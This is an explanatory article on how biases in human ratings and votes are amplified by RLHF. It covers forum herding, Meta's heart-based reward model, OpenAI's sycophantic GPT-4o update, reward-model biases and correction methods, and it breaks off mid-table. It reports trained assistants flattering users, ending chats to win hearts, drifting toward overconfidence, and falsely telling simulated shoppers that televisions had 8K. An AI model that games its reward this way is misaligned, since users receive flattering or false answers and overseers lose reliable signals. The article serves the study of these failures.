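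Herding can also get past the rule. Suppose two equally good comments appear a minute apart and would each get 40 upvotes. A friend of one commenter votes early, which raises that comment's final score by 25%, to 50. That is the average effect of a fake up-vote in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues. If the comment with 50 upvotes was the earlier one, the rule drops the pair. If it was the later one, the rule keeps the pair and labels that comment as better.

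The Stanford researchers acknowledge this problem, warning that a model trained on their data may not predict what people would choose if they voted without seeing the scores, which is how people normally rate an assistant's answers. They also note that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western and English-speaking countries.

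Their advice on training could make the effects of herding worse. They suggest using only pairs in which one comment has, for example, at least twice the score of the other, because these give a clearer signal. In their test with the cooking forum, this improved accuracy on most of the held-out pairs. But those pairs came from the same forum, where visible votes as well as quality can give a comment a large lead. A model that learned to predict large leads would score well on that test, whatever caused the leads.

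The time rule may introduce its own bias. The preferred comment is almost always the later one, so a model could learn to reward signs of lateness, such as opening with "as others have said" or correcting a mistake in an earlier comment. Neither would make sense in an assistant's first answer to a question.

Tastes also vary from forum to forum. The researchers report that a model trained on the cooking forum does poorly on the car forum. The Stack Exchange models, however, did well on subjects far from their training data. Researchers still use SHP. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained models on four of its forums. A larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds votes from Stack Exchange.

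### Do Reddit voters want what paid raters want?

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared SHP with six other preference datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. For each dataset, a program learned up to 32 ways in which paired answers tend to differ, and a language model described them in words. The researchers then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

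On Reddit, offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance raised a comment's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points, and using slang or informal language raised it by 7. Joking instead of giving advice raised it by about 3, so the joke in the cooking example is an extreme case.

Paid raters often had the opposite tastes to Reddit's users. Anthropic's crowdworkers were less likely to prefer an answer with flippant jokes, and an informal tone was the biggest disadvantage in PRISM, a dataset in which raters discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Arena's visitors were closer to Reddit's users and liked both jokes and informality. They disliked refusals most, and refusing lowered an answer's chances by 31 points, although many of those refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests.

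The study measured associations, so it can't separate the voters' tastes from the quality of the jokes. Volunteers may want entertainment while paid raters follow their instructions, or the Reddit jokes may be funnier. People wrote the Reddit comments, and language models wrote nearly everything else. If a cook's joke about raspberries is funnier than an early chatbot's attempt, the two groups could share a sense of humour and still vote differently.

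The differences matter when developers combine datasets, as they often do. If one group rewards jokes and another penalises them, the preferences partly cancel out, but preferences that the groups share add up. Reddit's users favoured answers that didn't hedge. Among Anthropic's crowdworkers, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points, so mixing these two sources wouldn't remove a bias against hedging.

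### Who clicks under an assistant's answer?

Forum votes come from several readers of the same text, but an assistant's answer usually has one reader, who will probably not click anything. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a "love" reaction. Users give one by pressing and holding the message and choosing a heart. The hearts are concentrated in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing. They often come at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" are twice as likely as average to get one.

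Only a self-selected minority of people vote on reviews, and the same is true of users who rate an AI assistant's answers. A popular review can still collect votes because it has so many readers. Each of the assistant's answers has only one reader, so a developer has to combine clicks on many different answers to many different people.

For training data, Meta's researchers labelled an answer 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. A helpfulness ratio ignores readers who don't vote, but here they count against the answer, although many of them may have been satisfied. Suppose 100,000 people get a correct answer about tax, another 100,000 get a kind goodbye, and all are equally pleased. If 50 people in the first group give a heart and 200 in the second do, the goodbye looks four times as good.

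Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million labelled messages, a tenth of which had received one. The model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals because users rarely give hearts to those. They then trained three versions of the assistant, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed and varying the weight on predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

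| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model, trained with the Bradley–Terry formula on paid annotators' comparisons. Under that formula, a 0.25-point drop means annotators would prefer the original assistant's answer about 56% of the time.

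The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. In the training data, a goodbye had often come just before a heart because the conversation was over and the user was happy, so the assistant learned to say goodbye even when no such conversation had taken place.

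### The GPT-4o update

A similar signal contributed to a much more public failure at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

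An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer wins:

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.4

At 40%, the flattering answer wins:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

The winning answer changes at one third. Below that point, the same answer keeps winning, so a developer might see little sign that the two signals disagree.

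OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the model's flattery. It gave no comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

The tests before the launch had a related weakness. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. But if people click thumbs-up on flattery during training, they will probably do the same in a test, so the test can't reveal that bias. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks and decided to trust the users' response.

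OpenAI said afterwards that it would add such a test and would block a launch over problems of behaviour or personality even if users seemed happy. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. It didn't say it would stop training on thumbs data.

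### What clicks are good for

There are good reasons to keep using clicks. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, who may not know what users care about. Users bring their own problems, bear the consequences of bad advice, and ask about things that no vendor would think to include in a set of prompts. There are also so many users that even rare clicks add up. At the rate Meta reports, a billion messages would produce about a million hearts.

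The lack of direct comparisons is not a serious obstacle either. Han and colleagues took a public set of Anthropic's comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full pairs. But every answer in that experiment had a label, and each label came from a rater who had read both options, so the result doesn't show that the few people who click represent everyone else.

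Clicks can also accurately predict future clicks. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the heart model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues recommend using the model to catch versions that users would like less, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They say it would mainly reward a positive tone if used alone.

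Signals that show whether an answer was useful later are harder to find. Han and colleagues looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. The odds of staying were 8% higher for every extra 10 percentage points in the share of first-day messages that got a heart. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. People who already liked the product may have clicked more hearts and stayed longer, so this doesn't show that the answers they liked had helped them.

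Training directly on whether people return would avoid relying on their first impressions, but Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a particular answer. Someone who comes back after a week may have had fifty conversations, with no record of which one led them to return. Return visits are also an imperfect measure of usefulness. One person may stay away because the answer helped them fix a leaking tap, and another may come back every day because they enjoy being flattered.

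## What does training do to a small bias in the ratings?

A biased rating used in training can affect every answer an assistant writes, whereas a biased helpfulness vote affects where one review is ranked. The effect can also be much larger than the bias in the ratings, because training can favour high-scoring answers far more consistently than raters do.

### How a 55% preference can grow

Take two answers of equal quality, and raters who pick the longer one 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a lead of 0.20 points, since ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. RLHF's exact solution multiplies the starting probability of an answer with reward r by e^(r/β), so a weaker penalty β means a stronger push towards high scores. If the starting assistant writes the two answers equally often, the trained assistant's odds in favour of the longer one are:

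e^(0.20/β) = (0.55/0.45)^(1/β)

With β at 1, the assistant writes the longer answer 55% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With β at 0.1, it does so 88% of the time, because its odds of writing the longer answer are the raters' odds raised to the tenth power.

The same reasoning works for a whole range of lengths. Let z be an answer's length, in standard deviations above or below the starting assistant's average. Assume that z follows a bell curve, that quality is independent of length, and that each standard deviation of length adds w points to the reward. The probability of each length after training is then proportional to:

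e^(−z²/2) × e^(wz/β), which is proportional to e^(−(z − w/β)²/2)

The new distribution of lengths is the original bell curve moved up by w/β standard deviations. If one extra standard deviation of length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, w is 0.20. With β at 0.1, the average length then rises by two standard deviations. Answers that averaged 200 words with a standard deviation of 50 would now average 300, longer than about 98% of the old answers.

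Training amplifies good preferences too. If raters pick the more accurate of two answers 60% of the time, an assistant trained with β at 0.1 would give that answer 98% of the time. That is a good reason to use a low β, but it would amplify a 60% preference for padding just as much.

### Why the real shift may be smaller

Lamparth and colleagues derive the same shift but say they don't intend it as a realistic model of RLHF. It can be far off, as one of their own experiments shows. They trained a small Llama model with β at 0.02 and subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). If the standard deviation of length was 50 tokens, the largest penalty would be 4 points per standard deviation, and the formula would predict a cut of 200 standard deviations, or 10,000 tokens. The average answer actually fell from 204 tokens to 170.

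An answer can't have a negative length, and very short answers lose reward for leaving things out. Training also ended after 600 steps, probably long before the assistant reached the theoretical optimum. A bias in the reward doesn't always noticeably change the assistant. Without the length penalty, the same training left the assistant's stated confidence unchanged, even though reward models often give hedged answers lower scores.

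The value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and some methods rescale rewards during training, so two developers who both report a β of 0.1 may be applying very different amounts of optimization pressure.

Raters' tastes may have limits as well. If they like extra length only up to a point, the reward might be wz − kz²/2, where k determines how quickly the benefit of extra length runs out. The average length then rises by:

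w / (β + k)

With w at 0.20 and both β and k at 0.1, the shift is one standard deviation instead of two. Even with β near zero, it would not exceed two, which would bring answers to the length these raters like best. But the reward model has to learn this limit from the comparisons, and it can't do so reliably if they contain few answers that long.

Finally, quality may be related to length. If extra words usually make answers worse, the lower reward for quality will limit the shift toward longer answers. If longer answers are usually better, the shift will be larger, but users will benefit from part of it.

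### Which traits grow

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a rule that doesn't assume a bell curve. When training pressure is weak, the average amount of any trait changes by roughly its covariance with the reward, divided by β. The covariance is positive if the starting assistant's high-scoring answers tend to have more of the trait than its low-scoring ones. When training pressure is strong, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can matter more than the averages and even reverse the direction of the change.

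For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change also depends on how often the starting assistant shows it. For the same difference in reward, weak training has about 25 times as much effect on an assistant that agrees with a false belief half the time as on one that does so 1% of the time. This is because training has little to select from when nearly all of an assistant's answers are the same in this respect.

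A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee it a higher reward. For example, if agreeing answers win 55% of the time against nine out of ten corrections but only 5% of the time against the tenth, each of the nine mild preferences adds 0.20 points for agreement and the strong one subtracts 2.94. The average is −0.11, so correction gets the higher reward.

To test whether real reward models favor agreeing with users or correcting them, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. When the researchers generated several answers to a question and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced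 it on the rest.

A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its starting version, which is a little surprising because the scores favoured correction on most questions. Exceptions where sycophantic answers scored highly might explain the increase, or the trained version may have learned from a reward with a different bias.

### Do reward models share people's tastes?

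So far, the size of the shift has depended on the raters' bias, but the assistant learns from the reward model, whose bias may be larger or even in the opposite direction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the two biases for length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to increase one of these features, then rewrite the result to reduce it again. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. In their example for jargon, an answer that says exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers tested four reward models on the same kind of pairs.

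| Feature | People preferred the version with more of it | Reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| List-like structure | About the same as the models | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less often |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |

People and reward models both favored structure, but people usually rejected the longer version, while the models usually scored it higher. This is close to a direct test of padding, and it suggests that when people prefer long answers in ordinary comparisons, they mostly like something other than the length.

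Across the five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Some of this conflict comes from noise in the human judgments. The agreement rates in the paper imply that, excluding pairs with no clear majority, all three people made the same choice in only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people choosing at random between two options would all agree 25% of the time, so even an excellent reward model couldn't reliably predict the majority choice in these pairs.

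The percentages in the table are more trustworthy because individual errors partly cancel out, but the figures for people still have margins of error of up to ten percentage points. The judges also had to explain their choices in writing, which may have made them more careful than ordinary raters. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves.

Language models used as judges preferred the more sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge to avoid human bias could end up with a more sycophantic assistant.

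### Where the extra bias comes from

All four reward models had learned from a public collection of comparisons called Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these comparisons. When only one of the two answers had list-like structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, close to the 55% in the example above. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these preferences as human choices, although not every preference in the collection came from a person.

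It seems odd that jargon won slightly more than half of these comparisons when people rejected it in most of the rewritten pairs. One explanation is that answers with jargon were better in other ways. Imagine raters who care only about accuracy and pick the more accurate answer 75% of the time. If the answer with jargon is the more accurate one in 60% of pairs, it will win:

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55

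A reward model that can detect jargon but can't judge accuracy will learn to add 0.20 points for jargon. It will add them to inaccurate answers that use jargon too, although the raters never cared about jargon. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the same problem in a reward model that was trained on the Skywork data and learned to exploit surface features that predicted the preferred answer.

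The reasons raters give fit this explanation. Skywork includes data from HelpSteer2, a project whose raters wrote down why they preferred an answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that 90.1% of these written reasons mentioned qualities close to the project's own criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness. Only 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors such as matching the user's views. The researchers attribute this to their instructions to focus on substance. But people can respond to style without noticing it, so it may still have influenced the raters.

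Reward models are also more consistent than people. If jargon adds 0.20 points and two answers are otherwise equal, the reward model will score the one with jargon higher every time, whereas raters with the same preference will choose it 55% of the time. Counting how often each favors a feature can therefore make a reward model look more biased than its raters when the underlying preference is the same.

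Consistency can't explain the results for length and jargon, though. People leaned against both, so a model that applied their preferences more consistently would have rejected them even more often. In the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, but the opposite signs matter more. Training with such a reward model could make an assistant's answers longer and more technical even if most people would prefer the opposite.

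### From the ratings to the finished assistant

Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train an assistant with these reward models. Han and colleagues' study of Meta AI comes closer to showing the whole process. They trained a reward model on users' heart reactions, and the assistant trained with it learned to say goodbye more often.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for amplification in the vocabulary of scientific writing. They gave two versions of a small Llama model the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. One version was the base model, and the other had been through post-training that included preference optimisation. The post-trained version used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the base model and "nuanced" about 84 times as often. The second figure is very imprecise because the base model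 used "nuanced" only once or twice in 2.3 million words.

Juzek and Ward then made 30 pairs of abstracts. The abstracts in each pair covered the same topic and were similar in length, but one used many of the words that the trained model favoured and the other used few. People from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, chosen to resemble the workers who often rate answers for AI companies, compared the two. The version with more of these words won 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons. If an assistant started with no preference between the versions, training on a preference of that size with β at 0.1 would make it about 2.6 times as likely to write the version with more of these words as the one with fewer.

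Even that small preference is uncertain. The main test treated every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between texts. Its results imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure could be 50%. Raters may also have disliked "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. When the wordier version contained it, they preferred that version only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out too much.

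Besides preference training, the trained version of Llama had training in following instructions and in safety, and nobody tested how a reward model would score the favoured words. The study shows that vocabulary changed a lot after post-training, but not how much of the change came from raters.

Ratings can also reduce variety. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that annotators systematically favour familiar text, which contributes to the loss of variety in assistants' answers after training. Extending the earlier calculation shows how. Suppose an assistant suggests one name for a cat 40% of the time and two others 30% each, and that raters pick the more familiar of two names 55% of the time when it is twice as common. With β at 0.1, training raises each probability to roughly the fourth power, then rescales them to sum to one. The most common name goes from 40% to about 61%, and the others fall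 to about 19% each. Users would see the first name much more often than the others, even if all three were equally good.

### Reviewers who imitate what works

People who write reviews can learn from votes too. Alba, Walasek and Spektor (2024), in *Attention-driven imitation in consumer reviews*, studied Steam, an online shop for computer games. Reviewers there can see up to ten of the most helpful recent reviews in the page's main column and up to ten of the newest in a narrow column beside it.

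Alba and colleagues reconstructed what was on the page when people wrote each of 2,897,361 reviews of 694 shooting games. They used a language model to measure how similar each new review was to the helpful reviews in one column, the most recent reviews in the other, and ten reviews from the previous 30 days that weren't on the page. New reviews were more similar to the helpful reviews than to the hidden ones, by 0.17 standard deviations. If similarity follows a bell curve, a new review would resemble a random helpful review more closely than a random hidden one about 55% of the time. New reviews were no more similar to the most recent reviews than to the hidden ones, even though the most recent reviews were visible. The order of the helpful reviews on the page made very little difference to how similar new reviews were to them.

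Reviews that resembled the top review also got more votes, after allowing for when people wrote them, but similarity accounted for well under 0.1% of the variation in votes. One extra standard deviation of similarity went with 0.019 standard deviations more votes, or about 1.4 votes. That is more than the median review's one vote because a few extremely popular reviews inflate the standard deviation.

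Alba and colleagues conclude that reviewers imitate successful reviews, though they acknowledge they can't be sure of people's motives. But the median review was only 13 words long, and helpful reviews may be longer and cover what most players care about, such as weapons and graphics. New reviews would then resemble them even if the reviewers had never read them. This would also explain why the newest reviews, which were visible but unrated, had no effect. A better test would compare each helpful review with reviews written shortly before and after it first appeared in the main column.

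If reviewers do imitate, the process resembles RLHF in that features that win votes become more common in later writing. But the pressure on reviewers is much weaker. They wrote 1.5 reviews each on average, usually after many hours of playing the game, so they had opinions of their own to express. An assistant gets scores on a huge number of answers during training, and the resulting habits affect its answers to everyone.

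On Steam, a review that successfully imitates earlier ones can move into the main column and influence the next reviewer. A single round of RLHF usually uses a fixed set of ratings, and the penalty keeps the assistant close to where it started. If the developer collects new ratings and starts another round from the trained assistant, it can move further from the original. In the constructed example, a second round would add another two standard deviations of length if raters still preferred longer answers.

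Steam's readers can also see several reviews on one page, so they may notice when the reviews are all alike and vote for one that says something new. A person who asks an assistant what to name a cat normally sees one answer and can't tell how many other people got the same suggestion.

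## Can the distortions be corrected?

Public sites often record the conditions under which someone cast a vote, such as the answer's position on the page and the vote count shown beside it. Researchers can use these records to estimate how much the conditions helped each answer, then subtract that effect. Ratings of an AI assistant's answers need less of this correction, but the distortions that remain are mostly tastes that raters share, which are much harder to separate from quality.

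### Adjusting the votes

*Beyond Exchangeability* (Lee, Jin and Mimno, 2016) presents a two-step model of voting called the Chinese Voting Process. A visitor first picks an answer to judge, or writes a new one. Answers lower in the ranking are less likely to be picked. In the simplest version, the chance is proportional to 1/(1 + rank), so visitors pick the top answer five times as often as the ninth. The visitor then votes for or against the answer, depending on its hidden quality, the votes it already has, and its length compared with the other answers.

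Because the model assumes that people tend to follow the tally, it gives more weight to a vote against it. Suppose an answer gets three helpful votes and then three unhelpful ones. Its estimated quality is 0.57 after the helpful votes, 0.24 after the first unhelpful vote, and −0.18 after the third. If the unhelpful votes come first, the final estimate is clearly positive, although a simple count would score both answers the same. Weighting votes this way makes sense if the early voters were copying each other. It makes less sense if the answer was about a program that later changed, since all six voters could then have been right.

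In this model, rank affects which answer gets the next vote, but not how favorably the voter judges it. If voters judge the top answer more favorably because of its position, the model overestimates its quality.

Counterfactual Voting Adjustment, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025, adds rank to the second step. (They are a different group from the one that graded camera reviews.) The chance that a vote is positive is:

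P(positive vote) = sigmoid(q + λ × R + ν × L + β / (1 + rank))

Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of positive votes that the voter can see, and L is the answer's relative length. The numbers λ and β measure how strongly a community responds to the tally and to rank, while ν measures the preference for length on a particular question.

If we ignore the tally and length, first place adds 1 point and fourth place adds 0.4 in a forum where β is 2. If 80% of votes on the first answer and 75% of votes on the fourth are positive, the fourth is the better answer, because it would get about 85% in first place.

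After fitting the formula, the method calculates each answer's chance of a positive vote at many ranks and with many vote histories, then averages the results so that all answers are compared under the same conditions. It does not average over answer length, so a preference for long answers stays in the final score.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the correction with two answers that each get three positive votes, one always in first place and the other always in second. The estimated quality is 0.466 for the first and 0.486 for the second, because approval is harder to win in second place. With three negative votes each, the second-place answer gets the worse estimate, −0.486 against −0.467. On a forum where a high rank brings approval, the first-place answer should get the worse estimate, because it drew negative votes despite its advantage. The example gives the opposite result because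 it estimates β from negative votes alone, which makes β negative.

### How much better is the adjusted order?

The researchers applied the method to the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities. Because the true quality of the answers is unknown, they asked GPT-4o to score each one for helpfulness. In 75% of communities, the adjusted ranking was closer to GPT-4o's ranking than either the ranking by votes or the ranking from the Chinese Voting Process was.

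The match was still poor. Liu and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the eight communities they report in detail, the adjusted ranking had a tau between 0.15 and 0.26, so it agreed on about 57% to 63% of pairs if there are no ties. The ranking by votes agreed on 53% to 59%. Agreement improved most on the politics forum, from 54% to 63%. On a forum for discussing the rules of a programming game, the vote ranking did slightly better than the adjusted one.

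Too few votes may be part of the problem. The researchers also generated artificial votes from their own formula, so the formula was correct by construction and they knew each answer's true quality. On artificial data modelled on the politics forum, which has about 17 votes per answer, their method and the Chinese Voting Process each put 74% of pairs in the right order, compared with 69% for vote totals.

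GPT-4o's scores are also a doubtful standard. Language models' ratings are biased by features such as length, and GPT-4o's input included the comments under each answer. Liu and colleagues used the tone of those comments as their other measure of quality, so the two checks aren't independent. Commenters can also see the votes and the order of the answers. A more convincing test would hide the vote scores and shuffle the answers for some visitors, then check whether the adjusted ranking predicts their votes.

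These methods correct for herding, and the newer one also corrects for position bias. They can't correct for voters' existing tastes. If everyone on a forum enjoys jokes, a joke will earn approval whatever its rank or current tally, and the formula will count that approval as quality. The methods also need the order in which votes arrived. The time rule for Reddit comments needs only timestamps, but it doesn't correct for herding.

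### Adjusting the ratings

Developers can avoid much of the work of correcting ratings by hiding other people's votes from raters and shuffling the order of the answers. Neither step removes distortions caused by an answer's length, confidence or agreement with the user, because raters still see these in the text.

Asking separate questions about accuracy and style should help raters who notice an error but let a pleasant style outweigh it. It can't help raters who miss the error, which may be why separate scores didn't clearly improve the crowdworkers' judgments in Wu and Aji's study.

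Another approach is to estimate the raters' bias while training the assistant. Ferrara and colleagues do this with BA-DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation that adds one number per rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ × (d(A) − d(B)))

The developer chooses a feature in advance, such as being long, and sets d to 1 for an answer that has it and 0 for one that doesn't. θₖ is how much rater k favours that feature. When a rater who likes long answers prefers a long answer to a short one, θₖ explains part of that preference, so the assistant learns less from it than it would if the same rater had preferred the short answer.

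Ferrara and colleagues introduced a bias themselves so that they would know how much there was to remove. They added signatures to the answers in a public dataset and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured women's names. The starting assistant signed with a woman's name about half the time. Ordinary training raised this to about 96%, while the corrected training left it between 49% and 55%. Across two models and two kinds of name, the method removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

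They then used MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgments from 227 real annotators, and counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer. The table compares BA-DPO with R-DPO, an earlier method that subtracts a fixed penalty for each token. The gap is how much better the trained assistant's implied scores predict raters' choices when one answer is long than when neither is. A positive gap suggests that the assistant has learned to favor longer answers.

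| | Small model: tokens per answer | Gap | Larger model: tokens per answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 385 | +0.13 | 378 | +0.09 |
| BA-DPO, one number for all raters | 341 | +0.02 | 344 | +0.03 |
| R-DPO, fixed length penalty | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length. The fixed penalty removed more, but the negative gap suggests that it trained the assistant to give short answers even where raters had good reason to want long ones.

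It is unclear whether half was the right amount. The raters' choices alone can't show how much of a shared preference is a mistake, so the method depends on an assumption. Training starts with every θ at zero and the assistant at its original habits, and in practice the shared preference ends up mostly in θ. The assistant's original habits therefore serve as the standard. If the raters were right to want longer answers than it first gave, the correction discards some of what they could have taught it. A developer can set a different target, but choosing one takes judgment.

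Modelling each rater separately made little difference to the assistant, since one shared number worked about as well. The individual numbers did correlate closely with the biases planted in the simulated raters (at least 0.95), so they could help a developer decide whose work to check. The method corrects only for features that a developer has named and a program can detect, which is easy for length and formatting but much harder for flattery.

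### When one bias replaces another

Ferrara and colleagues had to weaken the length penalty to get the results in the table. At its published strength, the penalty cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens and raised the share with special formatting from 62% under ordinary training to 70%. The model could no longer gain much from length and seems to have used formatting instead.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Features that raters like tend to occur together, so removing the reward for one can leave training free to exploit another. Their experiment with length penalties on a small Llama model gives an example. The table shows averages over four training runs at each strength:

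| Penalty per 100 tokens | None | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty worked as intended on length, but the assistant also became more confident while getting more trivia questions wrong. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have missed this. Lamparth and colleagues think that once length was penalized, training pushed the assistant toward confidence instead. Hedges add words, and reward models tend to score them lower, so training with a length penalty discourages them in two ways.

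That explains only a small part of the damage. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and 15 of those 19 extra points came from lower accuracy. A strong penalty may simply have harmed the model. The trivia result at the highest strength is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 29% to 52%. Still, training without the penalty caused neither problem, so the penalty was responsible for both.

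Sycophancy didn't clearly change in this experiment, though it could in others. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers to Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. After allowing for the model and the post, answers that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A developer who rewards brevity might therefore also reward sycophancy.

Standard tests of reward models can't detect this kind of substitution, because they score a fixed set of existing answers, whereas training produces new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model with the same correction and the same test results can lead to success, substitution or outright harm, depending on which assistant a developer trains with it. This holds even if the testers know the real quality of every answer. The researchers also reviewed 30 published corrections, and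 none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

One of these corrections, by Huang and colleagues, subtracts from each score the typical score for an answer of that length. Across all answers in a standard test, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But training relies on comparisons between answers to the same question. In those comparisons, all four of the newer reward models gave higher scores to shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias, whether that had been towards longer or shorter answers.

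Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal activity. They compare this activity on long and short versions of the same correct answers, take the average difference as the direction that represents length, and remove that component before the model produces a score. Edits of this kind reduced the biases for length, position and confidence without significantly lowering accuracy on a general test. After the edit for confidence, reward models that could identify the right answer scored it higher when it was stated directly, while those that couldn't scored a hedged answer higher, which is roughly what a developer would want. The method didn't work for sycophancy, probably because no single direction represents it. When Lamparth, Fein and others later used the length edit to select answers, it improved results with four of five reward models.

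Lamparth and colleagues advise training an assistant briefly with the corrected reward, then measuring the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of its answers. Training could still increase a bias that isn't measured.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, address more than one quality of a response at once. They had GPT-4o guess which qualities, such as clarity or tone, had decided each of 10,000 preferences. They then added instructions to the prompts to keep the mix of these qualities the same through four further rounds of training. This stopped the assistant from drifting towards a few popular qualities and limited the growth in the length of its responses. The method addresses the amplification of bias during training but not the original bias, because the mix it preserves includes whatever was wrong with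 the first set of preferences.

### Asking after the outcome

All of these corrections start from a judgment of how useful an answer seemed. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried to get closer to how useful the answer turned out to be by asking for the rating later. It trained shopping assistants that could see the details of three products while the customer could not. A larger language model played the customer. In one version, the customer rated the conversation right after deciding whether to buy. In the other, it first found out whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

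With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the decisions got worse. When a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution and none of the three had it, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained on later ratings said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants. The researchers scored each decision −1 for a product that didn't meet the person's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on whether a cheaper one would also have been suitable.

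| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
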